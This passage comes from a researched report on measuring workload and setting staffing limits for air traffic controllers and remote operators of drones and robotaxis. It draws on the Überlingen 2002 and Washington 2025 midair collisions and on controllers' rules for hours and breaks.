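The most useful result in the table for staffing is that reported workload more than doubled from the light runs to the heavy ones, while the observers marked effectiveness down by only a tenth. The controllers seem to have kept the standard up by working harder, so their ratings rose before the service got much worse, which is the kind of warning a manager would want. Some of the gap may be politeness, though, since Stein suspected the observers were reluctant to mark down fellow controllers. He called the results "indicative rather than conclusive". The controllers also responded so differently to the same traffic that he advised supervisors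 to weigh any automatic prediction against what they knew of the individual controller.

*An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996) supports the use of ISA. In a laboratory tracking task, ratings given during the task correlated with ratings given afterwards, heart rate variability and task performance. In *Detecting Short Periods of Elevated Workload* (1996), Verwey and Veltman gave twelve drivers an extra visual or mental task for 10, 30 or 60 seconds and found that ratings detected even the 10-second peaks in workload.

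Some of this validation is circular. Hart and Staveland observed that self-ratings are the most common measure of workload and the standard by which researchers judge the others. Researchers have no independent measure of workload, so they often consider a measure good if it agrees with what people report.

### What the ratings miss

Answering the prompt is itself a task, and Stein's controllers thought the button presses added somewhat to their load. They were reluctant at first, but answering got easier with practice. Stein saw no apparent harm to their handling of the traffic, but had no unprompted runs for comparison.

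Busy people also skip the prompt. Most of the controllers said they missed one only when they were completely occupied, so Stein scored every miss as a 10. That was a sensible guess, but the 9.5 at the end of the heavy runs may partly reflect missed prompts rather than ratings the controllers gave.

Ratings can also stay flat while the work changes substantially. *HORUS* (2025) compared two ways of running a team of search robots, one with a mixed-reality display and one with remote driving only. The overall TLX scores were almost identical (2.43 and 2.48 on a scale of 1 to 5), but people with the display tended to send the robots to separate areas, while the others often drove one robot at a time and searched less efficiently. The similar overall scores also hid higher mental demand (3.1 against 2.5) and lower frustration (1.6 against 2.5) with the display, although ratings varied so much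 between people that either difference could be chance. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people operated robots about 10,000 kilometers away. The overall score stayed low and steady, but mental demand rose by about 15 percent in the second session, which might be an early sign of fatigue. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) warns that in short, game-like trials, ratings can be similar even when performance differs.

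A workload rating also depends on what came just before it. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) varied the number of drones from one episode to the next. After the swarm shrank, people rated their workload the same or higher than when its size had not changed, as if some of the earlier load had stayed with them. After it grew, they rated their workload the same or lower. The effects were modest, but a rating taken just after a rush may still reflect the rush.

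TLX scores are also hard to compare between studies. Researchers have scored the TLX from 1 to 5, on 21 points and out of 100, sometimes with weights and sometimes without. A score of 10 could mean almost no workload or a roughly average one, depending on the scale the laboratory used.

### Langley's four aircraft

The limit of four aircraft per remote supervisor comes from NASA's Langley Research Center, and the evidence for it is thin. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who heard Langley's researchers present their work at an aerospace conference in Orlando, told Aerospace America that they "indicated firmly that more than four aircraft would be problematic". Stouffer called it the first practical indication of what the ratio should be.

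The study was mostly about designing a screen. Florida Tech, NASA's partner, describes its part as user-centered design of a ground control station for several vehicles. In the live flights, five drones flew at once, but each supervisor watched only one. The researchers then simulated one person supervising several aircraft and collected comments on the display. For larger numbers, they used static mock-ups showing up to ten vehicles. Operators worried about the amount of information and thought that watching ten would significantly reduce their attention to the rest of the station. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new interface.

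That leaves five, six and seven unexamined. Aerospace America's account has no participant numbers, workload ratings or error counts. It quotes the paper as reporting consistent feedback that operators could not monitor multiple vehicles at once and would need more help from automation. Taken literally, that would put the limit at one. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, was more cautious than Stouffer and said the answer depends on what the operator has to do.

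Earlier tests of the same ground station were smaller still. Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues (2023), in *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, had six operators fly simulated aircraft and seven fly real ones, always one at a time, and collected usability ratings for the software. Then one operator, a member of the research team, controlled two aircraft together, one real and one simulated. That operator needed more information about the unselected aircraft and wanted the software to require confirmation of which aircraft was selected before it sent a command. A workload scale would not catch the risk of commanding the wrong aircraft, because an operator can do that while feeling comfortable.

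A later Langley experiment was better designed to find a limit. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, planned for 30 participants with pilot or drone qualifications, eight of whom had taken part by October 2024. Each watched ten-minute recordings of two or four air taxis while a memory test interrupted at varying intervals. Three times per trial, participants answered questions about the traffic, such as each aircraft's position, altitude and heading, and they completed the TLX at the end. The questions have right answers, so the researchers could check whether people who reported a light load knew where the aircraft were. The presentation came before any results. Because participants watched recordings, the experiment tests monitoring but not the harder task of helping one aircraft while the others fly on.

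Chancey and Politowicz also listed earlier estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle, which ranged from two aircraft to 12 missiles. The drone-delivery company Zipline has had one person for 24 drones. Chancey and Politowicz's own answer was "it depends". Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018) had similarly concluded in *Multi-UAS HITL* that performance often falls as vehicles are added, and that the point where it becomes unacceptable depends largely on the automation and the task.

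Wisk, which is developing a pilotless air taxi, wants one person to supervise three aircraft. In July 2026 it tested that ratio with NASA in a simulation of instrument routes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Air traffic controllers spoke directly to the supervisors in routine and abnormal situations (AIN, 2026). The measures included workload, situational awareness, delays and radio response time, according to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*. Those are the right measures to combine, but neither report gave any scores.

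### A hundred drones in a computer model

The FAA's rule for small drones prohibits one person from operating several at once. To inform a change to that rule, the agency funded work by ASSURE, a university research alliance. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) describes one supervisor overseeing up to 100 delivery drones, and another overseeing up to 11 drones that light controlled fires along a ridge. The delivery case includes 38 unexpected events and ten distractions.

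No person supervised those 100 drones. The original plan included a simulation with human participants, but a revision in September 2021 removed it and expanded the computer modeling. The models can help identify which assumptions matter, such as how often something goes wrong, and which experiments to run next, but they can't establish that a real supervisor would cope. ASSURE presented them as a guide to later tests with people.

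ASSURE's review of about 100 earlier papers found no field studies of vehicles flying missions like the planned ones. Most participants had no drone certificate or other aviation experience, and the groups ranged from two to 20 vehicles. The TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate their own workload, was among the most common measures, while few studies counted collisions, lost drones or airspace violations. ASSURE called this reliance on self-assessment a pressing challenge.

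Robot researchers still use the TLX, mostly to compare ways of controlling a robot. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, 24 people rated their workload at 9.66 out of 21 when a helper robot herded the swarm for them and 11.87 when they drove the swarm directly. The ten participants in *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) rated a drilling job at 61.7 out of 100 under remote control and 32.9 when the robot did part of it alone. Although the drilling score fell by nearly half, one person couldn't necessarily run twice as many robots, because a second robot adds the work of switching between them.

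*FleetScape* (2026) comes closer to the staffing question. Each participant supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones in separate sessions and rated each one on the Bedford scale, a ten-point scale from flight testing that uses a decision tree to estimate spare mental capacity, which is what a staffing planner needs to know. Participants gave these ratings after each session, though, so a bad minute with 15 drones would be lost in their overall impression.

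### When nothing is happening

A workload probe would be easy to add to a robot operations center, where agents already sit at screens and a row of five buttons would cost almost nothing, but the answers would be harder to interpret.

A controller's load usually rises and falls with the traffic, so a prompt every few minutes measures it fairly well. A remote assistant may go from idle to handling a difficult request and back within two minutes. A prompt every five minutes has only a 30 percent chance of catching a 90-second overload, and the hourly average would look low. Asking straight after a request would work better, and Verwey and Veltman's results with drivers suggest that people can rate even brief peaks. But Waymo's agents typically finish a request within seconds, so asking after every one could add a lot to their work. Asking after a random one in twenty would be more sensible.

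A workload threshold borrowed from controllers would mean little for robot supervisors. In the NASA and FAA simulation, controllers began to lose separation between aircraft at a complexity score of only about 4 out of 10, lower than the button labels would have suggested. A robot company would have to find its own danger point by comparing agents' ratings with their mistakes, such as bad advice that the car accepted.

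Underload is the harder problem. If nothing had visibly gone wrong, someone who had almost stopped paying attention would get a nearly perfect TLX score, reporting low mental demand, little effort, no time pressure, no frustration and good performance. ATWIT has the same fault because its lowest button means that all tasks are easily done. ISA has a separate key for boredom, but a manager who treats lower numbers as safer will read a 1 as good news. Chancey and Politowicz noted that awareness can drop under a light load as well as a heavy one, because people with too little to do become bored or complacent. Alertness also fades with time at the screen, whatever the rating, and people can't report what they failed to notice.

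The prompt interferes differently here. It gives an idle person something to do, so during a test hour it may raise the attention it is supposed to measure above its ordinary level.

Stein's scoring rule would also have to change. A missed prompt probably meant a controller was overwhelmed, but in a quiet robot center it could mean the agent is asleep or has left the desk. The company would need to check each missed prompt against the requests open at that moment. The agent's response time might be more informative than the number they choose, and Stein's equipment already recorded it.

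*AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025) adapts the TLX for people in cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Seven of its 19 questions can form a score for the takeover, and 13 can form a score for the time when the car is driving. One question counts toward both. A questionnaire for remote assistants could likewise score waiting and helping separately. So far only 25 people have tried the AV-TLX, all in a driving simulator.

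*Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compared ways to help automated vehicles past road works, found that remote operators could handle several requests in parallel, within limits, and were more satisfied with two requests than with one. Satisfaction is a poor guide to safety, but this finding suggests that the lightest load is not necessarily the best.

### Whether staff would answer honestly

Stein tried to get honest answers. All ten controllers confirmed that they had volunteered, and their ratings had no effect on their jobs. He identified each controller by an arbitrary code number so that nobody could trace the data back to a person, and he expected this anonymity to make the answers more accurate.

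An employee answering on the company's system has none of that protection. Motional judges its agents partly on speed, which gives a struggling agent a reason to press 3 instead of 5. If the company uses the ratings to decide how many people to hire, an agent who wants more colleagues has a reason to exaggerate. Pride also affects what people report. The controller on duty before the 2025 collision near Washington felt "a little overwhelmed" but did not ask for help, even though no company's staffing ratio was at stake.

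Some of these problems can be fixed. An outside body could collect the ratings under code numbers and show managers only the results for whole shifts, which would be enough to judge staffing but not individual agents. Trained observers could also sit in occasionally and rate the workload themselves. In Stein's study, observers' ratings correlated at 0.86 with the controllers' own, and the two observers mostly agreed with each other.

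A company could also rely less on opinion by slipping recorded requests with known answers into an agent's queue. Unlike Langley's technique of stopping the display and asking where the aircraft are, this could be done during live operations. A wrong or slow answer at three in the morning would reveal a lapse that the agent might not admit or even notice. Zoox already tracks how busy its remote staff are, and combining that record with test requests and occasional anonymous ratings would give a much better picture than any of them alone.

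## Two collisions under one controller: Überlingen 2002 and Washington 2025

Traffic limits and workload ratings apply to a job with fixed boundaries, but control room supervisors move those boundaries all the time. They combine positions when traffic is light, so that one controller works two jobs, and split them again when it builds up. Combining positions played a part in two midair collisions, one over Überlingen in southern Germany that killed 71 people in July 2002 and one beside Washington's Reagan National Airport that killed 67 in January 2025.

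### One controller, two screens

Germany had delegated the airspace north of Lake Constance to the Swiss control center in Zurich. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, led the inquiry, and its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the night of the collision almost second by second.

Two controllers and two assistants normally worked the night shift in Zurich, with the center's whole airspace merged into one sector. The manual still described two jobs for that sector. The radar controller talked to the aircraft, while the planning controller looked ahead on printed flight strips and warned the radar controller if two flights were going to meet. When the supervisor and the system manager went home at about 11 p.m., the senior controller also took over part of their work.

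In practice, once traffic thinned out, one of the two controllers went to rest in a lounge and usually came back in the morning. Managers had known about this for years and tolerated it. The lounge was out of earshot, so the controller in the room had to telephone for help. On July 1 the second controller left at about 11:15 p.m., and one of the assistants followed ten minutes later. The remaining assistant was not qualified to control aircraft, so one man was now the radar controller, the planner and the supervisor.

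The center was also redrawing its upper sectors that night, which took several computers out of normal service. The radar display was in a backup mode that did not automatically match flight plans to aircraft or show visual conflict alerts. In this mode the manual required seven nautical miles between aircraft instead of five. At 11:23 p.m. technicians switched off the direct telephone lines to neighboring centers, and the backup telephone then developed a fault.

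The controller knew only some of this. A memorandum mentioned the backup mode without explaining that the visual alert would be missing, and it left out the telephones. Both controllers said they had not known about the written instructions. Management had assigned a coordinator, who stayed close to the controller's workstation, and had kept a system manager on duty, but nobody told the controller why either was there. He assumed that the system manager had gone home and that he had taken over that job too.

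Then a delayed Airbus turned up for Friedrichshafen, a small airport on the lake. Neither controller had known it was coming when the second one left. The Airbus was on a different radio frequency, which the remaining controller worked from the next workstation, so he rolled his chair back and forth between the two. According to the manual, guiding an aircraft to its final approach takes a controller's unrestricted attention. He also had to tell Friedrichshafen that the Airbus was coming, and he tried the faulty telephone seven times.

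Meanwhile, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two were converging at right angles, both at 36,000 feet.

### The last two minutes

Both airliners carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without help from the ground. It tracks nearby aircraft by their transponder signals. A recorded voice first announces "traffic, traffic", and if the danger persists, it tells the crew to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

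| Seconds before the collision | Nautical miles apart | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | | A conflict alarm goes off at the neighboring center in Karlsruhe |
| 116 | | Karlsruhe starts telephoning Zurich; all 11 attempts fail |
| 50 | 9.9 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | 8.5 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | 7.1 | TCAS calls for a climb in the Tupolev and a descent in the Boeing; both go down |
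| 32 | 6.3 | An audible alert sounds in Zurich; nobody there hears it |
| 29 | 5.7 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend |
| 13 | 2.5 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent; the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | 1.5 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller's instruction came too late to keep the aircraft properly apart. When he began to speak, they were about eight seconds from breaching the seven-mile minimum. The message took nearly that long, and a 1,000-foot descent at the usual rate takes 40 seconds. The missing visual alert was set to appear two minutes before two aircraft came within 6.5 miles of each other, so it would have given him nearly two more minutes to act.

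Staff at Karlsruhe saw the danger in time but could not reach the responsible controller to pass on a warning. They might have broadcast one on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with that controller first.

The instructor in command of the Tupolev told the flying pilot to descend while the controller was still speaking. TCAS then issued an instruction to climb. A third pilot, who had no duties on that flight, pointed this out, and the instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller had heard no acknowledgment, so he repeated the instruction to descend. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left, and they kept descending.

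The Boeing's pilots followed their TCAS advisory within two seconds, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Eurocontrol's analysts later simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had accurately followed their initial TCAS advisories. The controller's instruction would probably have prevented the collision too if the Boeing had stayed level, since the Tupolev was 1,100 feet below its original height when the paths crossed.

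### Contradictory rules

The Tupolev's pilots had rules that could justify following either the controller or TCAS. Their flight manual called visual lookout and the controller's instructions the most important means of avoiding a collision and described TCAS as an additional instrument. Elsewhere the same manual prohibited any maneuver against a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer called the system a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots they must follow it. One ICAO document said pilots must avoid maneuvering against an advisory, and another left the choice to the captain's judgment. The European aviation authorities had published a leaflet that clearly gave TCAS priority, but it was only guidance. The crew had studied the system in a classroom and in a parked aircraft but had never practiced with it in a simulator.

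The BFU listed these contradictions among the systemic causes. ICAO has since given TCAS priority, according to Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, a page written for pilots. Crews now follow the onboard advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

The controller already had the rule he needed, which was to stop trying to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reported a TCAS maneuver. But the rule works only if the controller hears the report. The Boeing's crew did not report until 23 seconds after the advisory, partly because the radio channel was busy, and the controller did not hear them. TCAS could in principle have sent the advisory to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that function in 2002.

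The other systemic causes the BFU identified concerned staffing. Managers had not ensured that every open workstation was staffed through the night, and they had tolerated the resting arrangement for years. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, received the most criticism and accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly. Keeping the second controller in the room would address the BFU's staffing finding more simply than a new management system would.

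### Twelve aircraft over the Potomac

At Reagan National, a local controller clears airplanes to take off and land, and a helicopter controller guides helicopters along routes that follow the Potomac. On the evening of January 29, 2025, one person was doing both jobs. At 8:48 p.m., an Army Black Hawk and a regional jet arriving from Wichita collided half a mile from the airport. The official report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, gave Congress the agency's full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

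The tower gradually relaxed its rule on keeping the two jobs apart. Under its 2016 procedures, the helicopter position "must be open". Brian Soper (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that by 2023 this had become "must normally be decombined", and that in 2024 "must" became "should". On the day of the accident, a separate helicopter controller worked for less than an hour and a half, and the positions had been combined for more than five hours when the aircraft collided.

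The supervisor decided when to combine them, guided by a list of seven factors that included staffing, weather and traffic. The list had no guidance on how to weigh the factors or how much traffic was too much. The tower had also dropped its requirement to log the time and reason for each change, in either 2023 or June 2024 (the NTSB's analysis gives both dates).

In the 20 minutes before the collision, the Washington controller was handling between 7 and 12 aircraft. About 10 to 15 minutes before it, he had 10, five airplanes and five helicopters, and felt "a little overwhelmed". He thought about asking for a separate helicopter controller, but then a helicopter left and the load felt manageable again. He told investigators he would have asked if two more helicopters had arrived.

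About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller was handling 12 aircraft, the most in those 20 minutes. Airplanes had increased from five to seven, while helicopters were back at five. His personal rule for requesting relief was based on helicopters, so it gave him no reason to ask. The tower's procedures and training did not cover how or when to request relief.

The Washington controller and the pilots made 29 transmissions in the last two minutes before the collision, about one every four seconds. These involved only six of the aircraft, and he had to keep track of the other six without talking to them. Early in this period he warned the helicopter about the jet. He meant to warn the jet about the helicopter later, but never did.

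The tower's conflict alert went off 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. The controller responded about six seconds later by asking the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. FAA rules called for him to issue both crews a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, a way to avoid it. The NTSB thinks he asked the question because it took less mental effort than composing a safety alert. He may also have become less responsive to the conflict alert, which was audible behind 18 of his transmissions in the previous half hour. Earlier research estimated that more than 80 percent of such alerts are false alarms or need no action.

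### The other causes in Washington

Workload was only one of the causes. The NTSB's case page, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. A helicopter flying at the route's 200-foot ceiling along the eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to Runway 33. Controllers at the tower had wanted to move or remove the route since a near collision in 2013, but the FAA had not acted.

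Even those 75 feet depended on accurate altimeters. The Black Hawk was at about 278 feet, but its altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so the crew would have believed they were below the route's altitude limit. The total altimeter error could exceed 100 feet even when each part of the system was within its permitted error. Of 523 helicopter flights on that stretch of the route, 260 broke the altitude limits at some point.

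The system also relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported the jet in sight almost immediately. The jet was one of several points of light near the horizon from his position, and investigators concluded that he had probably mistaken another light for it. Because of poor reception, he had not heard the word "circling", which would have suggested that the jet was about to turn toward Runway 33. Later, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction to pass behind the jet.

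The jet's TCAS gave a traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision but could not issue a climb advisory, because the system suppresses these advisories during descent below 900 feet to avoid false alarms near airports. The pilots had learned to follow TCAS over a controller and not to maneuver on a traffic warning alone. In a simulation of a newer system, allowing advisories down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 percent.

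All this limits what the Washington accident can show about staffing. The NTSB found that combining the positions increased the controller's workload and hurt his performance, and that they should have been separated given the traffic. But it said only that the helicopter "might have received" a better warning if they had been. A separate helicopter controller would still have been dealing with a pilot who was looking at the wrong light and flying too high on a badly placed route.

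### The supervisor on the third chair

The tower had fewer controllers than its target that night, but enough to staff both positions. The supervisor was responsible for splitting them and saw no need to. He told investigators that there had been only one helicopter at a time in the hour before the accident, although there had been five at the earlier peak and five again at the end. He was following the traffic by listening to a loudspeaker and looking out of the window. He saw the collision but did not remember the conflict alert.

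The supervisor had been working for more than four hours, over two of them as supervisor. The controllers' union contract limits time on position to two hours without a break, but it does not cover supervisors. Homendy's testimony cites a 1989 laboratory study in which people who had monitored simulated air traffic for more than 90 minutes took longer to notice complex events, such as two aircraft on the same path at the same altitude. The NTSB concluded that the supervisor's long stretch of work and his complacency probably made him less alert.

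That conclusion is plausible, but it is inferred from his working hours, since nobody measured his alertness. The procedures also didn't specify a number of aircraft to watch for or a method for combining the risks of darkness, steady helicopter traffic and airplanes arriving too close together. A well-rested supervisor could have missed the same buildup, though he would probably have noticed the difference between one helicopter and five.

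The board asked the FAA to limit supervisors' time on position, give them a risk assessment tool, and require every tower to log the reason whenever someone combines another position with local control, but NTSB recommendations are not binding. The FAA closed the dangerous stretch of the helicopter route and, in January 2026, restricted the use of Runways 15 and 33 when helicopters are operating nearby, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026), but those measures address the route rather than staffing.

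### What combining saves

Some of the Washington controllers preferred to combine the positions. They told investigators that it gave them a better picture of the traffic and reduced their workload, because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague.

The Washington controller was handling seven airplanes and five helicopters, which made 66 possible pairs that could come into conflict. If one controller had taken the airplanes and another the helicopters, 35 of those pairs, including the one that collided, would have been split between them. The two controllers would have had to talk to each other about any of those 35 that became a problem. When traffic is light, one controller who sees all of it may well be safer than two who divide it.

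The argument for using one controller to avoid coordination weakens as traffic grows. Two controllers have to talk to each other, but the Washington controllers acknowledged that a second one also means another person watching the traffic and a less crowded radio. The NTSB's answer is that a controller watching only five helicopters would have found it easier to notice that one was heading for an arriving jet.

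The Washington tower also gave up part of the benefit of combining the positions, because the controller still used separate frequencies for airplanes and helicopters, partly to make it easier to split the positions again. Every pilot could hear him, but the airplane and helicopter crews couldn't hear each other, so the Black Hawk's crew missed the jet's crew accepting Runway 33. In Zurich, crews on the controller's two frequencies also couldn't hear each other, so they sometimes transmitted at the same time, and he often answered only after they repeated their calls. The NTSB has asked the FAA to study whether everyone in Washington should share one frequency when the positions are combined. Sharing a frequency would lead to more blocked calls, because more people would be using it.

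Zurich's second controller was in a lounge and had to be reached by telephone, while the Washington tower had people in the building whom nobody called on. In both places, the people who had to decide whether to get help were badly placed to do so. Zurich's controller was also the acting supervisor, so he would have had to notice his own overload while moving between two screens. Washington had a separate supervisor, but he misjudged the traffic, and the controller judged it by a rule of thumb that proved unreliable.

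The general risk added by combining positions is unknown. Towers combine them every night without a collision, and two disasters are little evidence of how often combining ordinarily causes trouble. A study could compare close calls with the hours when positions were combined, but it would need a reliable log. Inspectors found changes missing from the Washington tower's log even while the rule was in force, and the tower later dropped the rule.

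### A trigger that doesn't depend on asking

A robot operations center combines work when one agent covers two cities overnight, or answers routine requests while also handling a collision. The center needs a written rule for when to split that work, and the rule can't be based only on the number of vehicles. A cap on aircraft might have forced a split in Washington but would not have in Zurich, where the controller had three aircraft, far below a typical monitor alert parameter.

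His trouble came from the mix of work and the state of his equipment. A useful trigger would therefore include conditions such as these:

- an agent has two different kinds of task open at once, such as a path request and an injured rider
- a tool that agents rely on, such as an alert or a telephone link, is out of service
- the number of open requests, or the time they have been waiting, passes a set level
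- the colleague who would take over is too far away to return before the work piles up

The last condition needs to specify how quickly the backup agent must return. Suppose one agent works the night alone and gets 20 requests an hour that take a minute each, which fills a third of the agent's time. Then a car is hit, and the agent spends 40 minutes dealing with the rider, the police and a tow company while about 13 other requests arrive. If the backup agent needs ten minutes to get to a desk, the company has to call that person as soon as the collision is reported, before a queue builds up. Waymo's separate Event Response Team avoids this problem as long as somebody is on duty there at all hours.

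Robot companies have an advantage because software already distributes their requests. It can send the next request to another agent without anybody asking, and without the handover briefing a controller needs when taking over part of a sector. The controllers' argument about coordination is also weaker here, except when several cars block the same junction. Two agents each choosing a path for one car could easily steer both into the same gap, so one agent should take all the cars at that junction while the others handle requests from elsewhere.

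Companies tend to update their systems when demand is low, which is also when the fewest agents are on duty. The Zurich control center did this and lost its conflict alert, its telephones and half its controllers within about ten minutes. A robot operations center that takes a tool offline for maintenance should add staff until the tool is back, and tell agents exactly what is missing.

### Someone who watches the load

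Automatic triggers will miss things, so somebody on each shift should monitor how busy the others are and have the authority to call in help or withdraw vehicles. This person shouldn't answer requests at the same time. Washington's supervisor relied on a loudspeaker and the view from the window, but a supervisor in a robot operations center needs a live display of each agent's load, which Zoox's monitoring could supply.

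The agents have to know this person and their role. At Zurich, the coordinator spent the evening near the controller's workstation but was no help, because the controller did not know what his role was.

The load watcher also needs breaks, which is easy to forget because the watcher appears to be doing nothing. May Mobility gives its agents a break every 75 minutes, but a company with that policy would gain little from it if a supervisor could work an entire shift without a break.

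Software could automatically log each time a supervisor combines duties, which would give regulators the data that Washington's tower lacked. But the NTSB also wants the log because supervisors are more likely to think about the risk if they have to write down why they are combining positions. An automatic record would not have that effect, so the company should still make the supervisor type a reason.

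### When the agent and the car disagree

Remote agents and onboard software will also conflict. An agent may approve a path that the car's software classifies as unsafe, or the car may swerve while an agent is telling it to go straight. Überlingen strongly supports deciding in advance which one prevails, because following either the controller or the onboard collision-avoidance system alone would probably have kept the aircraft apart.

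The onboard system should normally take priority in avoiding a collision. Zurich's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, while TCAS recalculated the danger every second and coordinated with the other aircraft. A remote agent working from delayed video has a similar disadvantage.

But the rule can only settle a disagreement when the onboard system objects. In Washington, the jet's TCAS gave no instruction to climb or descend because the jet was below 900 feet. The Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus accepted wrong information from an agent without any effective objection. Agents can reasonably treat a car's refusal as final, but they shouldn't treat its acceptance as confirmation that their information is correct. The safest arrangement lets either the agent or the onboard system stop the car and requires both to agree before it moves.

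That arrangement fails when a car has stopped in a dangerous place and its software won't move it. Waymo has a tool for this situation that makes a stopped car creep forward. The agent using it is overriding the software, so the rule should specify which commands the software may still reject. A sensible version would let the agent override the software when it is uncertain about the route, but not when it detects a person or object in the way.

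The agent also has to know at once when the car has taken over. Zurich's controller gave his second instruction to descend without knowing that the Boeing was descending too, because he depended on a busy crew to tell him by radio. A car can report its maneuver automatically, and the agent's screen should then block new instructions until the maneuver is over. Agents should also practice conflicts between their instructions and the car's maneuvers in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had passed their TCAS course, but they had only 36 seconds to decide what to do the first time the system contradicted a controller.

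## Two hours at the screen: breaks, shifts and rest

The two-hour limit that covered the Washington controllers, but not their supervisor, is one of several limits on American controllers' hours. These limits come from a federal regulation, an FAA order and a union contract, which vary considerably in how binding they are.

### What binds an American controller

The oldest limit is *Maximum hours*, a 1962 rule on tower operators in the Code of Federal Regulations. An operator may not work more than 10 hours in a row, or more than 10 hours in any 24 without at least 8 hours of rest. The operator must also have 24 consecutive hours free of all duties once every seven days. The rule does not apply in an emergency.

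The rule is loose. Read literally, it would let someone alternate ten hours of work with eight of rest, which fits eight shifts and 80 hours of work into a week and still leaves more than a full day off. It also doesn't limit the time between breaks.

The FAA's own order is stricter about rest. For years it required 8 hours off between shifts, or 9 before a day shift. In April 2024 a panel of fatigue experts reported serious concerns about controllers' schedules, and the agency's head ordered a change within 90 days. The FAA (2024) told employees in a May memo that it had paused the change for talks with the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union. The talks led to the FAA and NATCA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), signed that July, which lengthened the rest between shifts to 10 hours, and to 12 hours before and after a midnight shift, meaning one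 with most of its hours between 10:30 p.m. and 6:30 a.m. The new rest periods also apply to overtime and swapped shifts.

The two-hour limit comes from Article 33 of NATCA and FAA's *Agreement* (2016), the union contract, under which employees "should not" have to work more than two consecutive hours without a break away from the operational area. Controllers have no duties during a break, but a supervisor can call them back. If controllers at a facility routinely work past two hours without a break, a union official and an FAA manager must meet and make a plan. Other breaks depend on staffing and workload.

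Controllers who work from the fourth through the sixth hour of a shift without an uninterrupted half-hour for a meal get half pay for that half-hour on top of their wages, so a missed meal costs the FAA a quarter of an hour's pay. The protection is weakest on midnight shifts, when staffing may restrict or rule out breaks under the contract. The contract calls for longer breaks on those shifts where possible, and for lighter work in the last two hours.

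The contract was extended in December 2024 and runs until August 2029. The union extended it because, as NATCA (2024) warned its representatives, the law lets the FAA drop "permissive" subjects, those it has no duty to bargain over, as soon as a contract expires. Article 33 was on the union's list of such subjects, so the FAA could drop the two-hour limit if the contract lapsed.

The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

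| Limit | Set by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours in a row; 24 hours off every 7 days | Federal regulation | In force |
| 10 hours off between shifts | FAA order | In force |
| 12 hours off after a midnight shift | FAA order | In force |
| 12 hours off before a midnight shift | FAA order | Suspended through December 31, 2026 |
| 2 hours without a break | Union contract | In force, worded as "should" |
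| No forced overtime on days off for more than two sets in a row | 2024 memorandum | In force |

### The week that runs backward

The suspended rule was aimed at a schedule that many controllers like, known as the 2-2-1. NATCA (2016) described the pattern in a bulletin on fatigue as two evening shifts, two day shifts and a midnight shift. One possible version looks like this:

| Shift | Hours | Time off before the next shift |
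|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 p.m. to 11 p.m. | 15 hours |
| Tuesday | 2 p.m. to 10 p.m. | 10 hours |
| Wednesday | 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. | 14 hours |
| Thursday | 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. | 8 hours |
| Thursday night | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | 81 hours |

The controller works 40 hours in under four days and then has more than three days off. The drawback comes on Thursday, when the controller gets up before dawn, works until 2 p.m. and has to sleep in the afternoon before working all night. Shifts that start earlier each day are also hard to adjust to, because most people find it easier to stay up later than to fall asleep earlier.

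A 10-hour rest moves the start of the last shift from 10 p.m. to midnight, and a 12-hour rest moves it to 2 a.m., so someone else has to cover the gap. In 2016 the union had suggested a milder fix, starting the last day shift an hour later and shortening it to seven hours so that controllers could sleep longer the night before. The 2024 memorandum went further and set up a working group to find alternatives that would eliminate the backward 2-2-1.

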